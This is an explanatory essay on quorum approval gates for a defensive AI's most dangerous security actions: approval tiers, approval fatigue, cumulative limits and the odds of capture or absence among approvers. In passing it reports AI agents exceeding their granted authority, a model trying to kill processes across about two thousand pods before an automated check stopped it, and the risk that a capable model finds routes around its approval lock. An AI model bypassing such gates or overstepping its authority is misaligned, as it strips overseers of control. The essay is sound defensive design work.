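# Two-person rules, threshold keys and quorum approval for a defensive AI's most dangerous actions

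## What a quorum gate does and how it can fail

A quorum gate lets an action happen only when enough approvers, which can be people, organisations or machines, have agreed to it. The oldest and simplest version is the two-person rule. Banks split a vault's combination between employees, some firms and charities require two signatures on a cheque, and American missile crews need two officers with separate keys. Larger versions use a k-of-n rule, where any k of n appointed approvers are enough, so three directors out of five can release a payment when the other two are away. Cloud providers now sell quorum gates as software. Amazon Web Services, for instance, lets a customer name a team of approvers and block an operation, such as opening a backup vault, until a set number of them consent.

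A defensive AI is an AI system with authority to act against attackers as well as warn of them. Its mildest actions, such as quarantining a laptop, can interrupt one employee's work for an afternoon, and anyone can undo them. More serious actions include disabling user accounts, taking a payroll server offline and cutting a factory off from the internet. The AI may also wipe machines, since a clean reinstallation is often the surest way to remove an intruder, but wiping destroys any data that wasn't backed up. The gravest actions disable infrastructure that belongs to someone else. The server from which an attacker sends commands may well be a hijacked machine in a university or a clinic, and its owner may not know about the attack.

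### Why one decision-maker is not enough

In March 2026 an attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, showed how much damage is possible when one administrator account can wipe a company's devices. Stryker (2026) told its customers that the attackers had used Microsoft Intune, a legitimate tool for managing company devices remotely, to wipe its virtual infrastructure, and that laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers had stopped working. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* traced the wipe to a compromised Intune administrator account. Cybersecurity Dive reported damage to thousands of devices, while the attackers claimed to have accessed 200,000.

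Stryker at first believed the attacker had used no malware, but its *Customer Updates* (2026) later reported that investigators had found a malicious file that ran commands to hide the attacker's activity. The wiping itself was a normal function of the tool. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and some patients waiting for personalised implants had to accept new dates.

A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. This would certainly have made the attack harder, but it might not have stopped it, because a second account does not guarantee a second person. An attacker with enough rights might take over another administrator's account or create a new one. CISA also recommends a second approval for changes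 to administrators' roles, which makes it harder to promote a new account to approver.

A lone human operator can be malicious as well as careless. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Many aviation authorities and airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times. Such a rule takes effort to maintain, and the German airlines had dropped it by 2017.

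A single model deciding alone brings its own risks. It reads material that attackers can write, such as emails, log entries and file names, so an attacker can try to steer it without stealing a password. It also works fast enough to repeat one mistake across every machine in a company before anyone has read the first alert. And it might exceed its instructions. During 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents went beyond the authority people had given them and accessed outside systems.

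### What AI systems can do to a network in late 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run that finished (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute had not planted a route into the network, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed at every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

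The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI system was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services sooner than the testers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence authority, therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. Help Net Security also reported AISI's view that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on these results.

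The test measured attack, with no AI system on the defending side, so its results can't be used to estimate how well the same models would protect a network. They do show the kind of skill that a defensive AI built on such a model would have. Attackers will have that skill too. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects openly available models to reach roughly the Astra level during 2027.

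### The parts of a gate

A quorum gate has a requester, approvers, a lock and a target. The requester, usually the defensive AI in the cases that matter here, asks for the action. The approvers examine the request and approve or refuse it. The lock checks the approvals and physically or cryptographically prevents the action without them. The target is whatever the action affects, such as the company's own laptops or a stranger's server.

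Suppose the AI detects ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, on forty machines in an accounts department and proposes to wipe them. It sends the approvers the list of machines, the command and its reasons. When they reply, the lock checks that the replies come from appointed approvers, that nobody has voted twice, that the approvals have not expired, and that they cover exactly these forty machines. It issues the wipe command only if every check passes. When Intune is set up as CISA advises, the administrator who wants the wipe is the requester, a second administrator is the approver, Intune is the lock and the company's devices are the target.

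Designers can easily focus on the approvers and neglect the mechanism that enforces their decisions. If the AI already holds an administrator's password for those forty machines, it can wipe them without asking anyone. The gate also fails if one administrator can edit the list of approvers, or lower the number of approvals required, and then make the request. The Zero Energy result matters here because a model that can find an unplanned route through a hardened network could presumably find one around a gate on a network it can reach. Designers therefore can't assume that the AI will go through the approval process.

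### Wrongful action and blocked action

A wrongful action is one that the gate lets through but that should not have happened, such as wiping a healthy hospital ward's computers because of a false alarm. A blocked action is one that should have happened but that the gate stops or delays. Delay counts because an approval that arrives after ransomware has reached the backups helps about as little as a refusal.

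A quorum gate can fail by letting an intruder trigger a dangerous action or by blocking the action when it is needed, and guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely. Suppose a small hospital has two administrators, and its defensive AI needs approval from one or both of them at night before it may shut down the hospital's network. If one approval is enough, an intruder who wants to cause a shutdown needs to steal only one password, and either administrator's will do. If both approvals are required, one stolen password is not enough. But if each administrator is unreachable one night in ten, independently of the other, the AI will be unable to get the approval it needs on one night in a hundred under the first rule and on nearly one night in five under the second.

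Nuclear planners called this the always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, write that political authorities demanded that nuclear weapons always be available for use, even after a surprise attack, and never be used accidentally or without proper authorisation. They add that many measures that served one demand put the other at risk.

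Their main case is the authority President Eisenhower gave the armed forces in the 1950s to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision. This allowed them to respond even if an attack destroyed Washington or cut its communications. But a commander with this authority had to have everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order, and so could make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. The main remaining protection was the commander's integrity. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis also risk escalation that nobody intended, even if neither side formally crosses a red line. A defensive AI that is allowed to disable foreign servers carries a milder form of this risk, because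 the servers' owners may retaliate.

Feaver and Geers acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. The United States prepared for a nuclear war that it never fought, whereas its networks are under some form of attack almost all the time. Delay is therefore a routine problem for network defenders, and staff who find the gate slow will be tempted to work around it. But frequent use can also give designers a record, which nuclear planners mostly lacked, of how often the gate opened when it should have stayed shut and how often it opened too late. That record will be thinnest for the gravest actions because they are the rarest.

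A clumsy gate can do badly on both failures, and some changes reduce one without worsening the other. If the hospital gives both administrators a dependable pager, the gate blocks fewer necessary shutdowns and is no easier for a password thief to get past. The designer has to trade one failure against the other only after making improvements like this.

### How an approver fails

An approver who is present and honest can still get the answer wrong. The mistake can produce either failure: a convincing but faulty summary can lead someone to approve wiping healthy machines, and someone who has seen too many false alarms can refuse a shutdown that the hospital needed. A second approver helps only if the two don't make the same mistake, and two people who read the same faulty summary may well make the same one. US Air Force policy on critical weapons sensibly requires both members of a two-person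 team to know the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other, since a second approver who can't spot a bad request adds little but delay.

A captured approver is under an adversary's control, whether by bribery, coercion, deception or break-in. Capture is much worse than the same number of honest mistakes scattered over a year because the adversary picks the moment. Whoever controls an approver can approve a wrongful action or withhold approval from a necessary one. Deception blurs the line between capture and error a little, but the difference is whether someone is steering the approver. An approver who misreads accurate evidence has made an error, while one who approves because an attacker planted the evidence has been captured.

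An attacker can also capture several approvers at once. In Zero Energy, AISI set the goal of obtaining the password hash of the built-in Administrator of a Windows domain, the group of accounts and machines that one directory governs. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that can itself be enough to log in. Whoever holds the Administrator's hash can usually take over every other account in the domain. If five approvers all sign in through that domain, requiring all five gives hardly more protection against this attacker than requiring one. Engineers use the term "common cause" for one event or weakness that makes several approvers fail together.

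When an approver is asleep, on a flight or cut off, the worst result under an ordinary gate is a blocked action. If the gate has a veto window, a fixed delay during which other approvers can stop an action already requested, silence counts as consent and an absent approver helps a wrongful action through. Attackers can also cause absence without persuading any approver to cooperate. The Stryker attacker wiped mobile devices, and an approver who could answer only on one of those phones would have been unable to respond just when the company needed decisions.

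When an approval fails to arrive, the approver may have considered the request and refused, may have been captured and be stalling, or may have a device with a flat battery. The gate stays locked in all three cases. The designer has to estimate the likelihood of each separately, because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Requiring more approvals protects against capture and, if the approvers judge independently, against mistaken approvals, but it also makes delays from absent approvers more likely. Appointing more approvers while requiring the same number of approvals covers for those who are unavailable, but gives an attacker more people to target.

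## Deciding which actions need several approvers

The designer of a defensive AI has to sort its actions into those it may take alone, those that one person must approve and those that need a quorum. Requiring a quorum for every action would be slow, and it would probably make quorum approval less safe, because people who answer dozens of requests a day stop reading them.

### Approval fatigue

The best figures on this loss of attention, known as approval fatigue, come from programmers using AI coding agents that ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These high rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

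A better test is whether people stop a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the answer. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had less to lose than on their own machines. Low stakes can't easily explain the fall within a session, because the stakes were the same throughout, but testers who had clicked through fifty prompts may have been hastier from the start.

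A quorum helps little when its approvers are tired. If two approvers each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, requiring both to approve catches about 25%. If each catches 5%, the pair catches about 10%.

Experience and high stakes don't seem to prevent careless approvals either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote did this almost as often as the rest. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported doing it more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate this habit.

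Some users switch off the approval gate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' file errors and found that automatic approval had played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Sending fewer prompts may not be enough to stop people from approving actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope requests. Another group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope requests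 that reached them. The comparison is loose, because Yan recruited some of that group later and each person's rules determined which requests they saw. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

All these people were approving alone, and most of the requests were minor. A director who gets one request a month to shut down a network will presumably read it more carefully than a programmer reads the sixtieth prompt of the day. The designer should try to keep requests that rare. But a long run of approvals is a poor reason to let the AI take an action alone, because Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

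### Five tests for an action

An action is reversible only if its effects can be undone. One command can reconnect a hospital's network, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose treatment was delayed by the outage. Reversibility also depends on the target's state, so the lock should check whether a machine has a working backup before assigning a wipe to an approval tier.

Reach means the number of people or systems an action affects, which can be much larger than the number of machines named in the command. Taking one server offline can lock out a whole company if that server checks everyone's passwords. An agent can also reach further than its operator expects. Anthropic describes an internal session in which its model tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The model also queued deletions that would have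 ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, but an automated check stopped it.

Actions that affect third parties' systems need more scrutiny because the defender knows less about those systems and their owners haven't agreed to the risk. For example, a defender usually can't tell whether the server an attacker is using also runs a clinic's appointment book, and can't restore the server afterwards.

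The speed at which harm grows can argue for fewer approvers. Suppose the AI's request is right with probability *p*, an approver catches a wrong request with probability *c*, a wrongful action costs *W*, and an intruder does *g* of damage per minute during the *t* minutes that approval takes. Ignoring good requests that the approver refuses by mistake, waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *W* > *p* × *g* × *t*

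Suppose an AI that is right nine times in ten proposes to wipe a server. Wiping a healthy server would cost $50,000, and an approver would catch half of the mistakes, so asking for approval saves $2,500 per request on average. If the intruder does $1,000 of damage a minute and approval takes ten minutes, waiting costs $9,000 on average, more than asking saves. But the AI could first cut the server off from the network, an easily reversible step. If that reduces the damage to $20 a minute, waiting costs $180. Approval is then worthwhile even if the approver is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, in which case asking saves $680. These figures are invented, but in practice a defensive AI that quarantines quickly can usually wait for approval before it destroys anything.

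Changes to the approval system itself need the strictest treatment, even when they are small and easy to reverse, because they can weaken the protection on every other action. They include edits to the approver list, the number of approvals required, the logs and the AI's own permissions. Raising the number of approvals needs the same care as lowering it, since a threshold that can't be met blocks every action that needs approval.

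### Ten actions, sorted

One workable rule is to count three warning signs: nobody can fully undo the action, it affects well more than one person's work, or it affects a third party. With no signs the AI acts alone, with one sign one person approves, and with two or more the action needs a quorum. Changes to the approval gate always need a quorum. If harm is growing quickly, an action that is easy to undo may move down one approval tier.

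| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Third party? | Harm while waiting | Changes the gate? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back one suspicious email | Yes, in seconds | One employee | No | Fast if someone opens it | No | AI alone |
| Quarantine one laptop | Yes, in minutes | One employee | No | Fast | No | AI alone |
| Take the payroll server offline | Yes, within an hour | All staff | No | Moderate | No | One person |
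| Cut a factory off from the internet | Yes, with some lost output | Whole site | No | Fast if malware is spreading | No | One person, or the AI alone while malware is spreading |
| Wipe one quarantined laptop that has no backup | No | One employee | No | Slow | No | One person |
| Wipe forty quarantined machines in accounts | Not fully | A department | No | Slow | No | Quorum |
| Shut down a hospital's network | The network yes, harm to patients no | All staff and patients | Yes, the patients | Fast | No | Quorum |
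| Disable a hijacked server at a clinic | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Varies | No | Quorum |
| Suspend an approver's account | Yes | One approver | No | Fast if the approver is captured | Yes | Quorum |
| Erase the record of past approvals | No | Anyone investigating later | No | None | Yes | Quorum, or better, nobody |

The rule is crude, and a single sign can be serious enough to need a quorum, as when wiping one machine would destroy the only copy of a company's research. The hospital is the hardest case, because delay and error can both hurt patients. Quarantining infected machines first may allow time for approval, and another option is to approve the action in advance for a defined emergency (pre-authorization). If an approver's account really has been captured, the AI should suspend it quickly, but an attacker who can trick the AI into suspending approvers one after another can block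 every action that needs them.

Some actions have no fixed effect. Running a script, for example, could have the effect of any action in the table, so an AI allowed to run any script has every other power as well. Such an action belongs in the strictest tier that any of its possible effects would need, unless the lock can restrict what the script does. Actions missing from the table should also wait for approval by default.

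### What existing services protect

Commercial services already put some actions behind approval. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, lists its protected operations in Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*. A customer can require approval for:

- changing the approval policies, the approvers or the single sign-on settings that control who can log in as an approver
- switching off a user's multi-factor authentication or resetting a password
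- activating or deactivating the customer's own encryption keys
- granting or revoking administrators' roles
- changing the guardrails on Snowflake's AI features
- changing how long deleted data stays recoverable
- changing network, session, authentication and password policies, or the connections that let outside systems log in and manage users

The list includes shortening the period in which a customer can recover a deleted table, but not deleting the table itself. This fits the test of whether anyone can undo an action, since a deletion is mostly an inconvenience while the table can still be recovered. Requiring approval therefore matters more for shortening the recovery period than for each deletion. A designer can apply the same approach to a defensive AI by protecting backups with a quorum, which makes many other actions safe enough for a lower tier.

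Every Snowflake policy must cover changes to the approval settings themselves. Intune, the Microsoft tool that the Stryker attackers used, offers a similar rule. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists device wipes, scripts, app deployments, role changes and the approval policies among the things that can require a second administrator. It also warns that a customer who requires approval for role changes too early may find that the approvers need a new role before they can approve anything, and that granting the role needs their approval. Intune doesn't notify anyone when a request arrives, so Microsoft advises administrators to contact approvers directly about urgent changes. A defensive AI that needs approval through Intune would need its own way to alert approvers.

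Products differ on whether a requester's own approval counts. In Intune, administrators can't approve their own requests. Snowflake requires two approvals by default but counts the requester's own if the requester is on the approver list, so a request may need only one other person. If a customer lowered the minimum to one and still counted requesters' approvals, a listed administrator could approve their own request alone. Snowflake recommends a minimum of two.

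Software acts on an account at Stripe, a payments company, through API keys, which work like passwords, and customers can tag the keys that AI agents use. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* treats a tagged key as an actor independent of the account's administrator. A business with only one team member can therefore require that person to approve the agent's payments, although it can't require a second approval for that person's own payments. By default, an agent with a tagged key needs approval to make refunds, cancel subscriptions, send payments or transfers, pay out money or convert currency. Customers can delete these defaults, which don't apply to an agent that uses an ordinary key.

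Defensive AIs should have separate identities for the same reason. If an AI acts under an administrator's name, the lock can't distinguish a second opinion from the same account approving its own request. But because the agent is the requester, Stripe's "two-party" rule involves only one human approver, which puts these payments in the one-person tier.

Amazon has published two tiered approval schemes for AI agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read data without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and calls for stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers, for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility, and has a middle tier in which the agent acts at once and notifies an operator.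 For a defensive AI, that tier suits actions like taking a payroll server offline if people can reverse them quickly and somebody reads the notifications. At night, when nobody may be reading them, the AI may in effect be acting alone. Amazon's own multi-party approval product is much narrower. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) lists four protected operations, all concerning backup vaults, and advises that the product may not suit operations that must run immediately.

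AWS advises against relying on a language model to sort actions by risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could write text that causes it to label a dangerous action low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final label. Models also sort unreliably without an attacker. When Yan had a model label software tools by what they could do and then simulated rules that blocked each kind of action, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. For five of ten difficult tools, the model gave different action labels on different runs.

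### Small actions that add up

Classifying actions one at a time misses the combined effect of many small ones. An AI that may quarantine one laptop without approval can quarantine two thousand in a few minutes, leaving the company with no working laptops even though each quarantine passed every test. An attacker who has learned the rules might deliberately steer the AI into doing this. Actions that need one approver have the same problem. Forty separate requests to wipe one machine each might go to forty different administrators, none of whom sees that a whole department's machines are being wiped.

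A cumulative limit closes the gap by counting actions together and moving the next one up a tier when the total gets too high. For example, the AI might quarantine up to 20 machines in any hour alone and up to 100 with one person's approval, and need a quorum beyond that. The details matter:

- The hour should be a rolling one. With a counter that resets at noon, the AI could quarantine 20 machines at 11:59 and another 20 at 12:01.
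- An AI that stays just under the hourly limit could still quarantine 480 machines in a day. For reversible actions, the designer should therefore also cap how many machines are in quarantine at once. Wiped data doesn't come back, so wipes need a longer window, perhaps a month.
- The limit should count the people affected across different kinds of action. Quarantining a laptop, disabling an account and closing a network port can each stop one employee working, so three separate limits of 20 would let the AI stop 60 people.
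- The lock should keep the count, and one count should cover every copy of the AI. If ten copies each have their own limit, the real limit is ten times higher.

Stripe lets customers require approval when a payment exceeds a set amount or when the number of requests within a period passes a threshold. A shop that allowed its agent fifty refunds a day of up to $100 each could still pay out $5,000 a day without anyone's approval, so a designer should also limit the total. Anthropic's automated check evaluates a chain of joined commands as a single action, which stops an agent from hiding a dangerous step among harmless ones. Anthropic also halts an agent after three refused requests in a row or twenty in a session. This catches an agent that keeps rewording a request to get it through, which a limit on completed actions would miss.

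Attackers can also exploit cumulative limits to block the AI's actions. An intruder could use up the AI's hourly allowance by triggering twenty false alarms on unimportant laptops, then start the real attack, and the twenty-first quarantine would have to wait for a human. Separate allowances for critical systems make this harder, because decoys on office laptops can't use up the allowance for the backup servers. The designer can set each limit somewhat above the largest number of quarantines that any past attack has needed. Ransomware that spreads faster than any of those attacks will still reach the limit, and the AI will need a human's approval to quarantine the remaining machines.

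## Choosing how many approvers there are and how many must agree

For an action that needs a quorum, the designer chooses *n*, the number of appointed approvers, and *k*, the number who must agree. With two administrators, the hospital could require one approval, which was too easy to steal, or two, which were too hard to get at night. Appointing a third administrator and requiring approval from any two is much better than either option.

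### Counting captures and absences

Suppose each approver has a chance *x* of being captured at a given moment, and that capturing one makes it no easier to capture another. The chance that *j* particular approvers are captured and the other *n* − *j* are not is *x*ʲ × (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(*n*, *j*) ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. An attacker who can make the request needs at least *k* captured approvers to get it through, so the chance of a wrongful action adds up every case from *k* upwards:

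chance of wrongful action = sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *x*ʲ × (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Now let *a* be the chance that an approver is absent, meaning unable to answer in time. The gate can spare *n* − *k* people, so it blocks the action when more than that are absent:

chance of blocked action = sum, for *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

If each approver independently has a 1% chance of being captured and a 10% chance of being absent, a 2-of-3 rule has about a 0.03% chance that at least two approvers are captured. This is the sum of 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 for the three possible pairs and one in a million for all three approvers. The same calculation gives a 2.8% chance (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.001) that at least two are absent. The table gives the results for other rules, and its third column adds a 0.1% chance that a single event captures every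 approver at once.

| Rule | Wrongful, captures independent | Wrongful, with a 0.1% common cause | Blocked by absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1-of-2 | 2% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 27% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.000005% | 0.10% | 8.1% |

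With two approvers, a designer can reduce the risk of approving a harmful action only by increasing the risk of blocking a needed one, or the reverse. With three, a 2-of-3 rule does better than a single approver on both risks. The company has to pay for more salaries, training and on-call hours, and it has to wait for the second-fastest reply instead of just one.

A captured approver can also refuse to approve. An attacker therefore needs *k* captures to force an action through and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one, and these two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. Raising *k* makes forcing harder and blocking easier by exactly one person each. To withstand *t* captures in both directions, a gate needs at least 2*t* + 1 approvers, of whom *t* + 1 must agree, so 2-of-3 withstands one captured approver and 3-of-5 withstands two. (Computers that have to reach agreement among themselves need more, 3*f*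 + 1 to survive *f* faulty ones.)

### The cryptologists' election

Requiring every approver to agree gives the lowest figure in the wrongful column for any given number of approvers, which makes it attractive for the gravest actions, but one lost key can then block the decision. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an association of cryptography researchers, cancelled an election for three directors and four officers after a key was lost. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key material needed to decrypt the result.

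IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had "irretrievably lost" a private key through an honest mistake. All three trustees had to contribute, so nobody could obtain the election result. The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates.

The association had required all three to stop any two trustees from working together to learn how individuals voted or to decide the outcome. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the cryptologists had apparently considered such collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. For the rerun, the association adopted a 2-out-of-3 rule and promised trustees a written procedure. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, the new rule cuts the chance of being locked out from about 3% to 0.03%. But two dishonest trustees can now open the ballots early.

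The association lost a month but could hold its vote again, whereas a company can't repeat its response to a ransomware attack. Unlike an ordinary absence, a lost key is permanent. If one approver in a 2-of-3 gate loses a key and nobody notices, the gate becomes 2-of-2, and its chance of blocking a needed action rises from 2.8% to 19%. Organisations should therefore make approvers use their keys regularly, with harmless test requests when there are no real ones.

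### When one event captures everyone

Going by the independent figures, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the chance of a wrongful action thirtyfold. The common cause changes this completely. If *q* is the chance of an event that captures every approver, the total becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × (the chance from the sum above)

With *q* at 0.1%, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 reduces the risk by only about a fifth, from about 0.13% to 0.10%, and adding more approvers cannot bring it below 0.1%. Halving *q* while keeping the 2-of-3 rule would reduce the risk to 0.08%, which is better than adding two approvers who sign in through the same system.

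Absences can also have a common cause, such as a phone outage. If such an outage makes everyone unreachable 1% of the time, a 3-of-5 rule blocks 1.8% of needed actions and a 2-of-3 rule blocks 3.8%. The 3-of-5 rule still blocks about half as many, so extra approvers seem easier to justify as cover for absence than as protection against capture.

Nighttime can be a common cause of absence, just as an outage can. Suppose approvers are always reachable by day but absent 30% of the time during the eight hours of the night. Each is absent 10% of the time overall, but a 2-of-3 gate blocks 22% of the actions needed at night, which averages 7.2% over the whole day instead of 2.8%. An attacker who knows the company's hours will presumably attack at night.

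### Where the input figures come from

The absence rate is the easier figure to measure. A company can page its approvers at random hours and count who answers in time. If 10 calls in 100 go unanswered, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to choose between rules. These drills should measure nights and holidays separately. They can't show how many approvers would answer during an attack that had wiped their phones.

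Capture is much harder to measure because known cases are rare and successful attackers try to stay hidden. Five approvers who serve for four years without a known capture give a company 20 approver-years of experience. Even if each approver had a 14% chance of being captured every year, a record this clean would occur about one time in twenty. Simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff fake malicious emails, measures who clicks on a link, which may be very different from who would approve wiping a hospital's computers.

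The 1% in the table is the share of time an approver spends captured, so it depends on how long a capture lasts. One capture every ten years that goes unnoticed for 36 days gives 1%. If the company notices after four days instead, the share drops to about 0.1%, and the independent risk for a 2-of-3 gate drops roughly eightyfold. This is a good reason to replace approvers' keys often, though doing so won't stop an attacker who strikes on the day of the capture.

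An error in *x* also has a larger effect as *k* grows, so the rule with the lowest calculated risk has the least reliable estimate. If the true value of *x* is 3% instead of 1%, the independent risk is about nine times higher for 2-of-3 and about 26 times higher for 3-of-5.

The 0.1% for a common cause is the least well-supported number. No single company will have seen enough such events to estimate their rate, so it can only list possible ones (a takeover of the login system, a forged emergency message that fools everybody) and guess how likely they are. AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that 0.1% could be far too low for approvers who share a Windows domain. The AI will also mostly ask for its most dangerous actions during an attack, when approvers are more likely to be captured than on an average day. The table is therefore useful for comparing rules and finding which input matters most,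 but its percentages are not reliable estimates of a company's actual risk.

### Approvers who make honest mistakes

The sums above count only captured and absent approvers, but honest approvers also make mistakes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models how these mistakes combine in an organisation that accepts or rejects projects. Each member approves a good project with probability *G* and a bad one with a lower probability *B*, and the organisation accepts a project if at least *k* of its *n* members approve. The chance that it accepts a project is the same binomial sum as before, with *G* or *B* in place of *x*.

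The best *k* depends on what mistakes cost. Let *β* be the expected loss from acting on bad requests divided by the expected gain from acting on good ones, if the organisation approved everything without looking. In Sah and Stiglitz's model the organisation should act on exactly *k* approvals out of *n* when

(*G*/*B*)ᵏ × ((1 − *G*)/(1 − *B*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > *β*

The left side measures how strongly that split of votes points to a good request. Each approval multiplies it by a number above one, and each refusal by a number below one. The best *k* is the smallest that satisfies the inequality.

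Suppose the defensive AI's requests are right nine times in ten, and a wrongful action does 20 times as much harm as blocking a justified one. Then *β* is (0.1 × 20)/(0.9 × 1), or about 2.2. If approvers pass 90% of good requests and 30% of bad ones, each approval multiplies the evidence by 3 and each refusal divides it by 7. With three approvers, two approvals and a refusal give 9/7, or about 1.3, which is below *β*, so all three must agree. With five approvers, four approvals and a refusal give 81/7, or about 11.6, while three approvals and two refusals give 0.55, so at least four must agree.

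A 3-of-3 rule and a 4-of-5 rule let through nearly the same share of bad requests, 2.7% and 3.1%, but 3-of-3 passes only 73% of good requests while 4-of-5 passes 92%. If blocking a good action were as bad as allowing a wrongful one, 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 would be the best rules. Sah and Stiglitz also prove that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. If members are equally prone to both kinds of mistake, one more approval for every two more members is about right.

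In their model, spare approvers can make a gate worse when the approvers are tired. If each approver passes about 86% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, two who must both agree catch a quarter of them. A 2-of-3 gate catches only 5%, and a 3-of-5 gate 2%, because a request can pass despite a refusal and most of the votes are approvals. Spare approvers improve the gate's judgment only if each catches more than half of the bad requests. Sah and Stiglitz show that a very large committee decides perfectly when the required share *k*/*n* lies between *B* and *G*, so a committee this careless would need more than about 86% of its members to agree.

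A designer could instead let any single refusal pause the request until someone has looked into it, so that one attentive person can again hold up a bad request. But one compromised approver could then stall every action, so this rule suits wiping quarantined machines better than shutting down a network under attack.

### Asking one after another

Sah and Stiglitz compare committees, whose members all evaluate a project at once, with two arrangements in which units evaluate it one after another. In a hierarchy, each level sees only the projects that the level below approved, and the top level must also approve, so a hierarchy accepts the same projects as an *n*-of-*n* committee. In a polyarchy, any unit can accept a project, and a project that one unit rejects goes to the next, so a polyarchy accepts the same projects as a 1-of-*n* committee.

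Asking approvers in turn takes less of their attention than asking them all at once, but it takes longer. Under the figures above, a bad request uses about 1.4 reviews in a three-level hierarchy, because most are refused early, and three in a committee. If every review takes five minutes, a good request needs fifteen minutes to pass through the hierarchy, while a committee whose members start together can finish in five. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that delay affects hierarchies most and committees least. A defensive AI with an intruder still at large should usually ask all its approvers at the same time. When an action can safely wait until morning, asking in turn spares later approvers from reading requests that earlier ones have refused.

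A one-person tier can become a polyarchy by accident. If the AI may take a refused request to another administrator, three administrators who each pass 30% of bad requests will together pass 66%. The lock should record refusals and attach them to any repeated request.

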